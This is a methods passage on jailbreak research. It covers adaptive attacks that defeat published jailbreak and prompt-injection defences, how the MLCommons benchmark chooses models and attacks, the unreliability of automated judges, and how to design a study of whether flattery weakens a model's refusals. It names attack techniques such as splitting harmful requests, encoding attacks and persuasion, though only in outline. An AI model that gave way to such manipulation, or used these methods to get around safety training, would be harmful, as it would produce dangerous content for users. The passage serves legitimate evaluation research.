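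Jailbreak research has no agreed limit on what an attacker can write and no formal definition of a harmful answer. Some apparent successes are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. Automated searches are inefficient and still miss attacks that skilled people find. Evaluation can also be circular. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges them, it may get a nearly perfect score even though both models miss the same harmful answers.

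Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting an image classifier, because some answers are never acceptable. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of ordinary attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The contrasting results of FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.6 Sol fit that distinction fairly well.

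They propose that each paper say whether it studies real security or aims to advance scientific understanding. A security paper can be valuable even if its measure of harm is imprecise, as long as the danger is clear. A scientific paper should choose a narrower problem that researchers can measure properly, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. This would make results easier to compare, though a defence against short prefixes might do nothing against jailbreaks that use a long conversation.

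The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the prompt-injection defences, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.

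Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge cannot explain the difference. But they deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail, not how much computing power an attacker with fewer resources would need. They also caution against ranking the defences by these success rates, because they tested the defences on different tasks. A paper that tests a defence on the newest model but uses only old prompts would still be open to their criticism.

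### How MLCommons chooses models and attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to choose models by a written rule rather than by habit. For its October 2026 release, Maple and colleagues started with the open-weight chat models available through Together AI. They ranked these by the previous month's downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They then split the models into two size classes and took the most downloaded in each, with at most one per developer in each class. They aimed for five models per class but lost two, so they tested three smaller models and five larger ones.

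Anyone can check a rule based on downloads, and MLCommons can apply it again as new models appear. It selects popular models, which are not necessarily recent. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, qualified for the 2026 panel because people were still downloading it. That is a good reason to test it if the aim is to measure the safety of models people use, but download counts don't measure how many people use closed systems.

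How models are divided by size also affects the results. The smaller models had an average resilience gap of about 21 percentage points, much higher than the whole panel's average. Gemma 4 31B, whose name puts it at the 31-billion-parameter boundary, counted as large, and it gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. If it had counted as small, that class's average would have fallen below about 16 points. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the classes preliminary.

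The team selected attacks using a classification that sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into eight categories by how they work. It implemented 12 attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each category. It tried each attack in several documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and kept the configurations that worked best. It later excluded one attack because the automated judge could not score it properly, which left one category without a result.

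Even so, some attacks did not reach their published success rates. Maple and colleagues suggest that the original studies used different definitions of success, different judges or more vulnerable models. Some attacks may also have been tuned to one model family and transferred poorly. The benchmark's attacks are secret so that developers cannot train against them, and its results do not show which ones fell short or by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which explanation applies to a particular attack.

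The panel's one known flaw is that it included Qwen2.5-7B, which had helped prepare the attacks. The team meant to exclude any such model but found the overlap only after testing. Qwen2.5-7B's resilience gap may therefore be too large. For the next version, the team will check for such overlaps before testing begins.

MLCommons keeps the benchmark current by releasing new versions. Version 1.1 is due to cover more attacks, use private prompts and select models more thoroughly, and later versions are to add closed systems. Regular releases matter because a fixed set of attacks falls further behind with every new jailbreak paper, as Fang and colleagues point out.

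However, updating everything at once makes trends hard to see. The reported gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5, released in October 2025, to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the drop is not evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. If each release also re-ran a few of the previous release's models and attacks with the new judge, readers could separate changes in the models from changes in the test.

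### Matching the target to the claim

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing down the claim they hope to make before they choose a model. The choice then depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Suitable targets | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How an attack works inside a model | An open-weight model with real refusal training | Whether other models work the same way |
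| How size affects vulnerability | Several sizes of one model family, with safety training as similar as possible | Whether the trend holds in other families |
| Whether a defence works | The defended model, attacked by people who know the defence | Whether someone will find a better attack |
| How great the risk is now | Current systems from several developers, tested as users meet them | Why an attack worked and how long it will keep working |

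A paper should state the exact version of every target model and the date of the test. Gringras found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave a date. For a closed system, researchers should also record which interface they used and whether each refusal came from a filter or the model, if the provider reveals this. For an open-weight model, they should keep their own copy of the weights.

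Measuring how often models answer requests without a jailbreak can change how vulnerable they seem relative to each other. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, DeepInception had similar success rates on Llama 2 (30%) and Vicuna (32%), according to the rubric. When asked plainly, Llama 2 answered none of the requests and Vicuna answered 24%, so the attack added 30 percentage points on Llama 2 and only 8 on Vicuna.

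Researchers also need to check that the target can perform the task the attack depends on. They can put harmless questions in the same cipher or story and see whether the model answers them correctly. Otherwise, a low success rate is hard to interpret. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, encoding attacks had low success rates, but Maple and colleagues could not say whether the models had recognised the attacks or failed to read them.

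The judge needs to be checked on answers from the target models. The MLCommons judge marked 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set as unsafe. That error rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have marked at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it marked only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge or different in some other way, so the error rate for the main results is unknown.

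Finally, the researchers should plan a re-test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* recommends updating only the claims that depend on the frontier. A claim that current chatbots resist flattery needs re-testing when OpenAI releases a model, but a measurement of how Llama 2 represents refusal does not. The researchers can state in their paper, in advance, which event or date should prompt the new test.

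### An example: does flattery weaken refusal?

To test whether a compliment makes a model more likely to help with a request it should refuse, a team would send each request with a compliment and again with a neutral passage of the same length. It would need many versions of both, because small changes in neutral wording had large effects in the 2025 persuasion experiments.

The choice of requests can decide the outcome. In those experiments, GPT-4o mini almost always complied with the drug request without flattery, so adding it could hardly have raised the compliance rate. The team should mainly use requests that the target sometimes refuses, and test more dangerous ones separately. It also has to confirm that the model can answer the requests correctly, perhaps by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty.

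Four possible choices of target would support different conclusions:

| Target | If flattery clearly raises compliance | If there is no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Flattery can influence a model with little refusal training | Flattery had no large effect on Vicuna, which says almost nothing about newer models |
| One recent open-weight model with strong refusal training | Flattery can weaken real refusal training, and the team can look for the cause inside the model | Any effect on this model is probably small, but other models may differ |
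| Four sizes of one recent model family | Flattery works in this family, and the effect may change with size | There is no large effect at the sizes that could do the task |
| Current systems from four developers | Flattery increased the risk on these systems on the test dates | These compliments had little effect on those dates, though filters may have hidden a weakness in the models |

The entries in the last column hold only if the study is large enough. In the 2026 persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, flattery raised compliance from 19% to 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 560 independent conversations with flattery and 560 without. With only 50 of each, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points, so even if the team found no difference, the true effect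 could be twice as large as the one found in 2026. Repeating a few requests many times would not fully solve this, since conversations about the same request are not independent.

If the team can afford only one target, the recent open-weight model is the best choice. The question is about refusal, so the target needs refusal training strong enough for a drop in refusals to be meaningful. Access to the model's internals would also let the team test an explanation, such as whether compliments weaken the signal along the refusal direction. Testing Vicuna would cost about the same, but the team would learn much less.

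A team with more money could also test the deployed systems. If flattery worked on the open model but not on them, the weakness would be real in at least one model, but the cause of the difference would be unclear. The deployed systems might have better refusal training, greater capability or a filter that blocked the answers. The team could narrow this down by testing a large open-weight model with and without a filter. For the re-test, it would write new compliments, try them on each system's successors, and rerun the original open model to check that the requests and the judge still gave the same result.
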